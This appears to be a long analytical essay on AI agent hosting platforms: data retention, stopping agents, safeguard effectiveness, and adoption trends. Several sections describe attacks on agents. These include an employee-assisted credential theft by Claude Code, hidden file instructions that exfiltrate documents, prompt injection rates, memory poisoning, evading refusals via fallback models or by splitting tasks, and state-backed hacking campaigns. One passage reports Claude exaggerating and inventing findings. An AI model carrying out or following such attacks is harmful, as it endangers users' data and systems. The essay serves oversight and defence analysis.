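In the self-hosted version of Claude Managed Agents, the customer runs the harness, the sandbox and the session log, and by default the harness calls Anthropic's API for the model. Vonk found in Anthropic's documentation that each call carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. These contain no names or content, but they encode when the customer's server created them. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage to a session, and the customer has no setting to turn them off. KIberblick, working from the same documentation, adds that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

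With these labels, Anthropic could tell that 400 calls came from one run even though the entire loop ran in the customer's data center. The labels therefore provide most of what hosting would add for linking calls to a run. Neither account establishes whether Anthropic uses them to look for misuse.

The labels disappear if the customer gets Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic also normally has no access to prompts and replies on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. On Microsoft's service, however, Anthropic processes the data itself, according to its *API and data retention*. A customer can therefore change how much Anthropic sees of an agent by buying the model elsewhere, without altering the agent.

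Claude Code also has a self-hosted option, but Anthropic gets a full transcript from it, whereas it may get nothing from the previous product. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* explains that code, secrets and finished files stay on the customer's machines, but that Anthropic stores the transcript so a user can resume the session from another device. According to Anthropic's documentation for the feature, session content goes to Anthropic even when the customer sends the model requests to Amazon or Google.

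### What the hosted runtimes keep

A developer that runs the harness has the session log, so it doesn't have to piece a run together. OpenAI keeps the state of each Agents API session so that the agent can continue later, and customers can delete sessions and published files. Even for customers who supply their own sandbox, the Agents API does not support zero data retention, an agreement under which the developer does not store a customer's requests and responses after answering them.

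Anthropic keeps the transcripts of hosted Managed Agents until the customer deletes them. It also keeps them when the customer runs the sandbox, because Anthropic still runs the agent and receives each tool's inputs and outputs.

A lasting record matters most for harms that emerge slowly, such as bias in a hiring agent. On the plain API, Anthropic keeps traffic from its newest models for 30 days, so the record of the agent's early decisions would be gone unless the builder had saved it.

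However, a customer with something to hide can delete a hosted transcript. Anthropic may still have some of it, because the 30-day rule for the newest models applies wherever it offers them. Anthropic may also keep, for up to two years, material that its automated safety systems have flagged.

Storing session history also puts off some customers whose agents handle the most sensitive information. Hosted Managed Agents do not qualify for zero data retention or for Anthropic's arrangement for American health records. KIberblick expects the self-hosted version to appeal mainly to companies that want agents in their internal systems but don't want an American provider to store the session history. If many of them choose it, Anthropic will see the least of what is done by agents that can reach some of the most valuable data.

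### Permission to read, and reading

A developer may have records that it isn't free to read. In 2026, Anthropic and its business customers disagreed over how much of the customers' traffic Anthropic could keep and review.

The dispute began in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to models whose abilities pose a higher risk if misused. The list now includes Claude Fable 5.2, the newest generally available model. The terms for these models override any earlier promise of zero data retention and allow Anthropic to conduct safety reviews.

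Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company retains data because some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A classifier that discards each request after reading it can't find that pattern. For customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

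Customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies including Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt them. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and replies.

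Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, about a month later, after working on it with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the traffic in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read anything. The system entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

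This supports the sceptic, because it lets Anthropic look for patterns across many sessions and accounts without hosting the agents or keeping the traffic itself. Anthropic's hosting service, Managed Agents, does not currently run sessions for customers who use the zero-retention form of these safeguards.

Sending the warnings to the customer works well if someone has stolen an employee's password or an agent has gone wrong, because the customer will want to know, but it works badly if the people who receive the warnings are the ones misusing the model. Anthropic has some protection against this because it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under an ordinary zero-retention agreement. It could therefore notice that an account keeps triggering them, even though it no longer has the text.

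Most of the review is automated. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations it retains under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged one, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. These are sensible protections for customers, but they also mean that no person may read a harmful run if no classifier flags it, even when every step took place on Anthropic's servers.

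Anthropic's autonomy study had a similar limit because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data themselves. They relied on Claude's classifications and checked them against internal data where they could. Privacy was less of an obstacle in Anthropic's own security tests, but Claude's three break-ins still went unnoticed at first.

KIberblick lists spotting unusual usage among the jobs that Anthropic does for hosted customers and that self-hosting customers must do themselves. So Anthropic evidently watches hosted agents to some extent, but the list doesn't show how closely it watches or what it would notice.

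### Stopping an agent

On the plain API, a developer can refuse a single request or suspend the account. A refusal stops the model from choosing the next step. It doesn't undo earlier steps or end a script already running on the builder's machine, and the builder's harness can send the same request to a different model.

Anthropic has made that last step easy within its own models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that on the plain API, a builder can name a fallback model in the request, and the API retries with that model if the first one refuses. In self-hosted Managed Agents, the fallback is on by default when the calls go to Anthropic's API. When a classifier blocks a request, a different and sometimes weaker Claude model may take over. Vonk notes that Anthropic chooses the model and doesn't announce the switch, although someone who later reads the session can see it. The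 customer can turn the fallback off with one setting.

This design makes sense because classifiers make mistakes, and one false alarm could otherwise ruin a job that has been running for hours. A weaker model may also be unable to do the dangerous part of a task, or may refuse it too. But the agent keeps going, so a refusal works more like a temporary downgrade than a stop. If someone has split a harmful job into simple steps, the weaker model may be good enough for the step that the classifier blocked.

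A developer that hosts the runtime can end the agent's loop, which leaves no harness to carry the agent's request to another model. If the developer also runs the sandbox, it can shut down whatever is running there. Anthropic presents interruption as a way for customers to change what their agent is doing. Anthropic could clearly interrupt a session too, since the harness is on its servers, but customers and outsiders can't count on that unless they know what would lead it to do so.

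If the customer supplies the sandbox, ending the loop only prevents further tool calls. Suppose the agent that investigates server errors has started a script that deletes old log files across the company's network. Even if Anthropic ended the session at once, the script would continue until it finished or someone at the company stopped it.

Anthropic would also have trouble seeing what the script did. It receives the command and whatever output the script returns. If the script deleted the only backup and returned just the word "done", Anthropic would not learn of the deletion. It also can't see what the customer's software does with session content after delivery. It can detect unusual patterns of use, but it can't tell that someone has stolen the key to the sandbox. If Anthropic hosted the sandbox, it could observe the script itself, but it still would not see what happened inside another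 company's system after the agent sent that system an instruction.

With the self-hosted version of Managed Agents, Anthropic has roughly the same powers as on the plain API. It can refuse model calls that come to its own API, but it can't log in to the customer's server to end a session or install a fix.

That may explain the condition Owen reported, which gives customers eight hours to act on a safety warning about the software. Vonk and KIberblick do not mention it in their accounts of Anthropic's documentation, and the public *Service Specific Terms* contain no such clause. The condition could be in a separate contract for the private beta, but for now it should count as unconfirmed.

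If the condition exists, it is useful mainly for repairing faulty software, where eight hours would be fast. Eight hours would be far too slow to stop an agent already doing damage, because an agent that took one step every ten seconds would take 2,880 steps in that time.

The table compares the arrangements. "Newest models" are those under Anthropic's 30-day rule.

| Arrangement | What the developer keeps | Can it link calls into one run? | What it can stop | What it misses |
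|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude API | 30 days of traffic for the newest models; under zero data retention, only classifier results and flagged material | Not reliably | Single calls or the whole account | Steps sent to other models, and anything the harness does not report |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI | Usually nothing; the cloud company holds retained traffic | Not reliably | Some calls; account action may need the cloud company | Usually most of the run |
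| OpenAI Agents API | Session state, until the customer deletes it | Yes | The loop, and the sandbox if OpenAI hosts it | Effects inside outside systems |
| Claude Managed Agents | Full transcript, until the customer deletes it | Yes | The loop and the sandbox | Effects inside outside systems |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Full transcript, until the customer deletes it | Yes | The loop, but not commands already running | Anything in the customer's network that tool results leave out |
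| Claude Managed Agents, fully self-hosted, using Anthropic's API | Same as the plain API | Yes, through the identifiers | Single calls or the whole account | The customer's server, logs and sandbox |
| Claude Managed Agents, fully self-hosted, using Bedrock or Vertex AI | Usually nothing | No identifiers | Some calls; account action may need the cloud company | Nearly everything |

### How much hosting adds

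The sceptic is largely right about short runs by a single agent. The last few model calls contain most of what happened, so a developer that reads them well would gain little from the session log.

The gain is larger for long runs and groups of subagents, where no single request shows everything the agents did, but much of that gain comes from knowing which calls belong together. Developers could ask builders on the plain API to label their runs, as Anthropic's self-hosted software already does. Labels would help when an honest builder's agent goes wrong, but a dishonest builder could put a new label on every call. Customers can't do that when the developer assigns the sessions itself.

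Hosting makes the biggest difference to stopping an agent, especially if the developer runs the sandbox as well as the harness. With a plain API, the developer can withhold the model's next answer, but a hosted runtime also lets it end work in progress. Stopping an agent a few minutes sooner could matter a great deal if it is deleting files or sending money. The sceptic's argument about model calls doesn't apply to this added control.

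How often that control prevents harm depends on how soon the developer notices a problem. The complete transcript greatly helps investigators afterwards, but during the run the developer relies on largely the same kind of automated classifiers that it can apply to a plain API. Hosting also doesn't cover customers who can't accept the storage it requires. For now, hosting probably helps developers modestly in noticing problems and considerably more in responding to them.

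## How well the safeguards on these platforms work

A developer that hosts an agent can interrupt it, but something has to flag the harm first, and the limits on the agent have to work until then. Most public evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from the developers' own documentation, accounts of past failures and reports on banned customers.

### What companies publish about their agents

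In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what companies had made public about 30 agents by 31 December 2025. From 95 candidates, they selected general-purpose agents that could use tools to pursue broad goals with little supervision. Each agent also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and either popular or made by a major company. The index covers 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

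Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers ran no safety tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to send corrections. About a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, testing and social impact. Across the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. Information was missing most often for the office platforms (66% of entries) and browser agents (60%), and less often for chat products (44%). Companies had published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. The researchers found documented testing by outsiders only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

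Only four agents, all made by frontier developers, had their own system card, a developer's report on the risks and test results of a model or product. They were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies often relied on tests of the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that such tests can give buyers and regulators false assurance, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

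Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so any improvement to those three model families reaches most of the market, and evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. An outage or safety regression in any one family also spreads widely.

The Index gives some support to the idea that a developer that controls all of an agent's parts can protect it better. OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness for ChatGPT agent, so it can coordinate its safety measures across the whole product. ChatGPT agent asks before sensitive steps, while Comet, the browser agent from the search company Perplexity, carries on without asking once the user has given it a task. Security researchers found several prompt injection flaws in Comet during 2025, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it.

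But developers built limits into their consumer products more often than into their platforms for building agents. Those platforms, including OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered optional guardrail modules, and the developers published little about any protections that were always on. An agent made with AgentKit could start when an event triggered it and finish without human involvement. If the builder had skipped the optional modules, the agent might have had few checks beyond those on the model itself.

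That finding is now old. OpenAI has since closed Agent Builder, AgentKit's main tool, and the hosted runtimes came out after the Index's cutoff date. The Index also left out kits that require programming, such as the Claude Agent SDK. The finding shows how one developer divided responsibility with builders in 2025, and learning whether the newer services do better would require repeating the assessment.

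Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields. Agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each. Claude Code is also one of eight agents for which the researchers list known security incidents or reported concerns. These findings are compatible because the Index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their agents are. A company that looks for faults and publishes them will score well, and readers can't tell whether a product is safe if its company publishes nothing.

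### Asking the user

Anthropic disclosed much more in May 2026, when it published an account of how it contains Claude in its chat site, Claude Code and Cowork. Willison (2026), a programmer who often complains that sandboxing products are poorly documented, called it a "fantastic overview".

Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

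The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. If 99% of requests were harmless, an attentive user would approve 99% of them. Anthropic's account doesn't include the share of harmful requests that users refused, which would be a more useful figure. Still, "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of launch, and some users turned the requests off, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations.

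Anthropic's first remedy was to have Claude Code ask for permission less often. It added a sandbox in which Claude Code can read files and change those in the user's project, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, and the remaining ones are more likely to be worth checking.

The second remedy, auto mode, has a classifier make many of the decisions. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent took 1,000 actions and 10 were overeager, auto mode would stop about eight of the 10 and wrongly block about four of the 990 harmless ones.

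A tired person clicking through 1,000 requests would probably miss more than two such actions. But two missed actions per 1,000 add up across many agents, and one of them might delete something important. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode as an extra safeguard inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Asking users for approval also works only if they understand the request. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can read a command and see what it would delete. Anthropic did not expect the same of office workers, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has shared.

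By that reasoning, approval should work better for some of what OpenAI's Dots do. Most people can judge a request to spend $300 on a television, as long as the request describes the purchase accurately. A request to give an agent access to a new service is harder to judge, because the consequences depend on everything the agent later does with that access. If a Dot asks for permission dozens of times a day, its user may also stop reading the requests.

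### Limits on what the agent can reach

A firm boundary protects the user even when no one is paying attention. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defenses tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included stealing the employee's own cloud credentials. Anthropic repeated the task 25 times, and Claude stole the credentials in 24 of them.

Anthropic's model-level defenses work largely by comparing an agent's actions with what the user wants. They had little to detect here because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent could reach would have reliably stopped the theft.

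This is good evidence for careful defaults, but it doesn't show that a developer has to host the agent. Claude Code usually runs on the user's machine, and Anthropic has open-sourced its sandbox software, so a builder could put similar limits around another company's model.

The boundaries themselves have had faults. An outsider showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork send the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter let the transfer through. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check inside the virtual machine that rejects any credentials not issued for that session.

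The check had to run near the agent, because on Anthropic's servers a request from Cowork looked the same as a request from any other customer. Anthropic's control of the destination therefore did little to help it recognize the theft.

Outsiders also reported flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, including three that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code acted on settings stored in a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted that project. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer first.

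Anthropic's disclosure program worked, since the company learned of these flaws and fixed them. But a builder who assumes that the serious faults have already been found is relying on outsiders as well as the developer's own engineers.

Developers and customers are also limited in what they can learn from watching an agent. If a planted instruction leads an agent to leak data, the log may show only a successful, authorized call. A full session record, one of the main advantages of hosting, may therefore not help an investigator who doesn't already suspect that call. Isolation can also prevent customers from monitoring an agent. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

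### Prompt injection

Anthropic reports results from a prompt injection test by the AI security company Gray Swan. Single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to earlier results, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

Persistence alone could explain an increase of that size. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

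```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%
```

The measured figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because some tasks were much harder to attack than others, or because 0.1% is rounded. Either way, a defense that stops 99.9% of attacks protects much less well against someone who can keep trying.

Attackers can also target many agents at once. If 100,000 agents each read a page containing an attack with a 0.1% success rate, about 100 of them would follow the planted instructions. In practice, the number could be much higher or lower, because agents that share a model and a harness will tend to resist or fall for the same attacks.

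These results don't establish how safe computer use is. Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and the test also covers agents that don't work through a screen. A computer-use agent may be easier to attack, because it can encounter hostile text on any page it opens, and its clicks are harder to check than named tool calls. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt injection flaws in two of the five browser agents in the Index.

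If a planted instruction gets into the notes an agent keeps between sessions, the agent will read it again every time it starts. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents store more, and says good classifiers will need to check what an agent loads at the start of each session. The risk seems especially relevant to products such as Dots, which may work for the same person for months.

### Misuse of Claude Code

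Approval requests and sandboxes do little against customers who mean to do harm, so the developer has to recognize the harm itself.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

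Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and shared technical details with partners. It didn't publish how long the criminal had been active before Anthropic noticed, but the 17 organizations were affected over about a month, so the operation had probably been going for weeks.

Anthropic detected a larger operation in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, sometimes making several requests a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

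Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organizations. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active for days after the first detection. The report does not give the campaign's start date, so the time to detection is unknown here too. It attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, which suggests that Anthropic's systems detected the attack only after a good deal of activity.

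Anthropic wrote the harness in both of these cases, and that didn't prevent the attacks. In the second, the group built its own software around Claude Code to track the campaign and combine the results of many sessions, so Anthropic's harness was only one part of a larger agent that Anthropic did not control.

One obstacle the group faced was Claude's unreliability, rather than a safeguard. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Developers are working to remove such errors because they affect honest customers too. More reliable models will also be more useful to attackers.

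### Faster attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include hacking, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, notes links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

The hacking cases took much less time than a ten-day investigation. In *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, Riley (2026) reports that associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, agents collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Another group, which included two undergraduates, attacked about 50 organizations.

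If an attacker can finish a break-in within three hours, a developer has to detect and stop it within that time, though a ban the next day can still protect later victims. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies. These responses reduce future harm, but they don't show that Anthropic usually acts before the first victim loses anything.

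The report is weak evidence about hosting in particular. Riley doesn't separate the attackers who used Claude Code from those who wrote their own harness, and Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel rather than as typical misuse.

Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Stronger safeguards may be part of the reason there were so few. But the public could not use Fable 5 until June, when most of the period had passed, and Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release in April. The report also excludes any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

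Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about them to study the attackers' methods. The attackers increasingly used AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

Several hundred bans a year show that Anthropic detects real attackers, but not what share of them it detects. If 1,000 accounts were carrying out such attacks, 832 bans would cover about 83% of them, but if 20,000 were, the bans would cover only about 4%.

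### The release pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

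Amodei was writing about models more capable than those already on sale, and Claude Fable 5.2 remains available, so the pause doesn't mean that Anthropic considers its current filters useless. But a company that gives up sales to improve its classifiers presumably takes their weaknesses seriously, and its admission of those weaknesses is more informative than a favorable test result it chose to publish.

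The pause is also relevant to the argument for central platforms, because hosted agents depend on largely the same classifiers as other agents. Even if Anthropic moved every builder onto its hosted runtime, it would still have the problem Amodei described.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that much of AI's risk depends on developers' safeguards and on their willingness, or legal duty, to hold a model back. Withholding a model gives its developer central control without a hosted runtime. It protects people from that model in every harness, including those that builders write, but not from other companies' models. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while strengthening its monitoring and controls.

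### Testing one model in two harnesses

None of this evidence shows whether the same model does less harm in a developer's harness than in an outside one. Someone could test that directly by giving one model the same tasks, tools and permissions in several harnesses: a developer's hosted runtime, the developer's kit on a builder's machine, a popular open-source harness and a bare loop like the one early builders wrote.

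The test would need to measure several outcomes separately, because a harness could improve one and worsen another:

- how often a planted instruction succeeds, and how much damage follows
- how often the agent completes a harmful request from its own user
- how often it takes a harmful action that no one requested
- how long the developer or builder takes to notice and stop it
- how many ordinary tasks it completes, and how many the safeguards wrongly block

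The last measure matters because a harness that makes an agent more capable may also make it better at harmful tasks. A weak harness could appear safe because its agent rarely finishes anything. Researchers would therefore have to compare harm among agents that do a similar amount of useful work.

Evaluators should test each harness twice, first with its default settings and then with the strictest settings a careful builder could reasonably use. If the developer's harness is safer only with default settings, its advantage comes from better defaults, which outside builders could copy. If it is still safer when both harnesses use strict settings, hosting itself may add some protection that builders can't easily reproduce.

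With strong models, the test would need many attempts. If prompt injection succeeded 0.1% of the time in one harness and 0.2% in another, researchers would need about 23,500 attempts per harness to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Automated attacks make that many attempts practical, and a doubling of the success rate would matter on a platform with many thousands of agents.

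A laboratory test would still miss how real builders behave. They may connect too many accounts, ignore warnings or turn off protections that slow them down. To account for this behavior, a developer could randomly assign new customers different default settings, all meeting a reasonable minimum standard, and count the security incidents that follow. Comparing existing customers would be less reliable because careful companies may prefer hosted platforms.

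Someone other than the seller should run the test so that the results are convincing. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. They would be well placed to stage harmful runs on the hosted runtime without warning the monitoring team, and to measure how long the runs continue.

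## Whether the platforms absorb existing agents or add new ones

If an agent is safer on a developer's platform than in its builder's own harness, moving existing agents onto the platforms reduces total harm. But if the platforms mostly attract people who would not otherwise have built an agent, total harm could still rise, as in the rebound argument. Telling which is happening requires knowing where people built agents before the platforms opened and which agents have moved since.

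### Where builders made agents in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied companies' agents between April and November 2025, before Anthropic or OpenAI sold its current hosted runtime. It drew on interviews with 20 teams that had an agent in regular use or in a pilot, and on an online survey with 306 responses, 86 of them about agents at one of those two stages.

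Of the 20 teams, 17 had written their own harness and called a model's API directly. The other three used outside frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made agent parts. Two of the 17 had built their prototypes with a framework such as CrewAI and then replaced it with their own code. Some teams wrote their own code because the agent had to fit their company's systems, and some because security rules banned certain outside libraries. Others found the agent loop easy to write.

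About 61% of the survey respondents who answered the question used a framework. LangChain led with 25%, and OpenAI's experimental kit, Swarm, had 3.6%. But only 29 people answered, so Swarm's 3.6% is one person. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, a Berkeley course and meetings about agents, where framework enthusiasts may be more common than in the average company.

The interviews and the survey differ on frameworks, but the developers' own kits barely appear in either. However, 17 of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly from the large developers, so a developer or a cloud company was already receiving most of these agents' model calls.

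### Surveys and telemetry from 2026

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records from customers' software rather than survey answers. More than 1,000 customers use Datadog's monitoring tools on programs that call language models. The share of organizations using an agent framework rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the start of 2026.

That growth came before Anthropic opened Managed Agents in April 2026, so builders were taking up agents quickly without a hosted runtime. But Datadog's method will be less useful for tracking what happened after the launch. Datadog detects frameworks by looking for their code inside a customer's program, and a harness on Anthropic's servers leaves no code there. A company that moved from LangChain to Managed Agents would look like one that had stopped using frameworks. Datadog's list also includes OpenAI's Agents SDK without a separate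 figure and omits the Claude Agent SDK.

Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* reports much wider use of OpenAI's Agents SDK. Among the respondents Temporal classed as successful, 51.1% were building agents with it, compared with 30.2% of the rest. Temporal sells software that keeps long-running programs going, so its respondents may be unusually serious about agents. Even so, the contrast with one person in 29 suggests that the developers' kits became much more widely used in a year. Builders run these kits themselves, so this is stronger evidence that OpenAI's code is spreading than that agents are coming under OpenAI's control.

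Many programmers use a finished agent instead of building one. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 70% of the people who use several agents every day use Claude Code, while 18% build their own with OpenAI's SDK.

Agent use is also growing overall. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026), an investment firm's survey with 1,048 responses (AI Engineer, 2026), found that it nearly doubled in a year. Among teams that use agents, 89% now let them write data, up from 52% the year before, although most still require a person to be involved. An agent that can change records can do more damage than one that only reads them, so the average agent may have become riskier wherever it runs.

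### What the usage figures count

None of these surveys counts the agents on hosted runtimes, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published that number. Existing figures measure other things, such as the million daily users of DeepSeek's harness, whose code anyone can run.

Amplifying (2026) counted 225.8 million code changes on public GitHub attributable to coding agents, and 83% came from Claude Code. The count mixes units, using saved changes for some agents and pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes) for Codex. It also misses work without an agent's signature, and a home-made agent may not leave one. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic's harness is very widely used, but Claude Code often runs on the user's own computer.

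Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Eight in ten organizations said agents had already brought a measurable return, so many companies were evidently committed to agents before Managed Agents existed, and some would have kept building them without it.

One customer story shows how hard it can be to separate old agents from new ones. Anthropic's *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* (2026) describes a 1,100-employee company that delivers legal documents. After the company gave its staff access to Claude, they began automating their own work. *The hurdle was git, not the AI* (Vonk, 2026) explains that these automations ran as scheduled tasks on employees' own desktops, where nobody could see all of them. The technology chief, Brandon Fuller, moved them to Managed Agents.

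Fuller then had fifteen non-programmers from departments such as finance and marketing each build an agent with Claude Code. All fifteen had one working within a week, and they went on to train their own teams. Within a month the company had more than fifty agents, which probably include both automations from people's desktops and entirely new agents.

It is also unclear how much of the growth the platform caused, because the employees had started building things before they had a hosted runtime. According to Vonk, they struggled most with the routine of working on shared code, and many thought "PR" meant a personal record in running rather than a pull request. Fuller had to teach them that himself.

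### Every's move from OpenClaw

Every, a media and software company, has described its own move in more detail. It had built a product named Plus One on OpenClaw, the open-source agent. *Introducing Plus One* promised a capable AI coworker from the first day, and Every gave one to each of its employees.

By May, Every (2026) reported that the agents had caused more frustration than efficiency. They said they had no connection to apps when they did, and some answered requests with the word "Terminated". Every blamed part of this on OpenClaw's frequent updates, which often introduced new faults while fixing old ones. Each employee also had to repair their own agent, which suited few people except those who enjoy tinkering. The company was already considering Managed Agents as a replacement.

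Every made the change in October. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written summary of Every's post, says that the company had been running dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines, restarting them after crashes and renewing their expired access tokens by hand. ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026) says that Every also deleted more than 86,000 lines of code and closed Plus One, which had kept few of its users. The whole company now shares one agent instead of using personal ones.

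This is a clear case of a platform absorbing existing agents, though the builder moved them because of upkeep rather than safety. A single agent on the platform replaced dozens outside it and now serves everybody. It may well have access to more of the company's information than any of the personal agents had. If a developer reported only the number of agents on its platform, this move would add one to the total, and nobody could tell how much risk had moved.

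The same company also built a new agent on the platform. Ray Data Co's *Mini-Vibe Check* (2026) reports that Marcus Moretti, who manages Every's writing tool, set one up with Managed Agents in April. Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, was pleased to have the time back but uneasy that Anthropic now sold a skill his staff had spent months learning. They could probably have used that skill to build Moretti's agent themselves.

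### The agents that stay outside

OpenClaw kept releasing new versions after the developers began selling something similar. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covers a major new version in September, with changes to installation and security, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) documents another release in October. If OpenClaw becomes easier to install, it will compete better for people who now choose a platform to avoid installing an agent themselves.

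Some organizations run OpenClaw where no AI developer can monitor it. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes a multi-user version in which every workspace connects to the organization's own model server. Users can schedule recurring jobs and choose from more than 700 add-on skills. Claude Code and Codex are also installed and work with the local models without an API key, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses run there without sending either company any model traffic. United Nations University also reports that OpenClaw has 363,000 GitHub stars, but a star takes one click and shows interest more than use.

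LiteLLM, which makes software for switching between models, considered Anthropic's hosted platform and declined it. The platform was close to what LiteLLM wanted, but LiteLLM did not want to depend on one company's models and harness. It built its agent on its own platform, which it also promotes to others. Many companies may also want to avoid depending on one supplier, since Datadog found that more than 70% of organizations use three or more models.

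LiteLLM's first version started a new sandbox for every session, even when an employee had only asked a question. LiteLLM then separated the agent from the sandbox, much as Anthropic had done. It may have learned this from Anthropic's published design or worked it out independently. Either way, an outside builder now has one of the main technical advantages of the hosted runtimes.

KiloClaw, an independent service that hosted OpenClaw agents for $55 a month, has closed to new customers, according to ClawBeat's *When to pay for a managed AI agent* (2026). People who would have signed up must now find another host, run OpenClaw themselves or choose a frontier developer's product.

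### Agents for people who never built one

Even combined, these builders are few compared with the people who use consumer agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that in a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent. That figure includes people who tried Muse once and left, so some of the accounts are probably idle.

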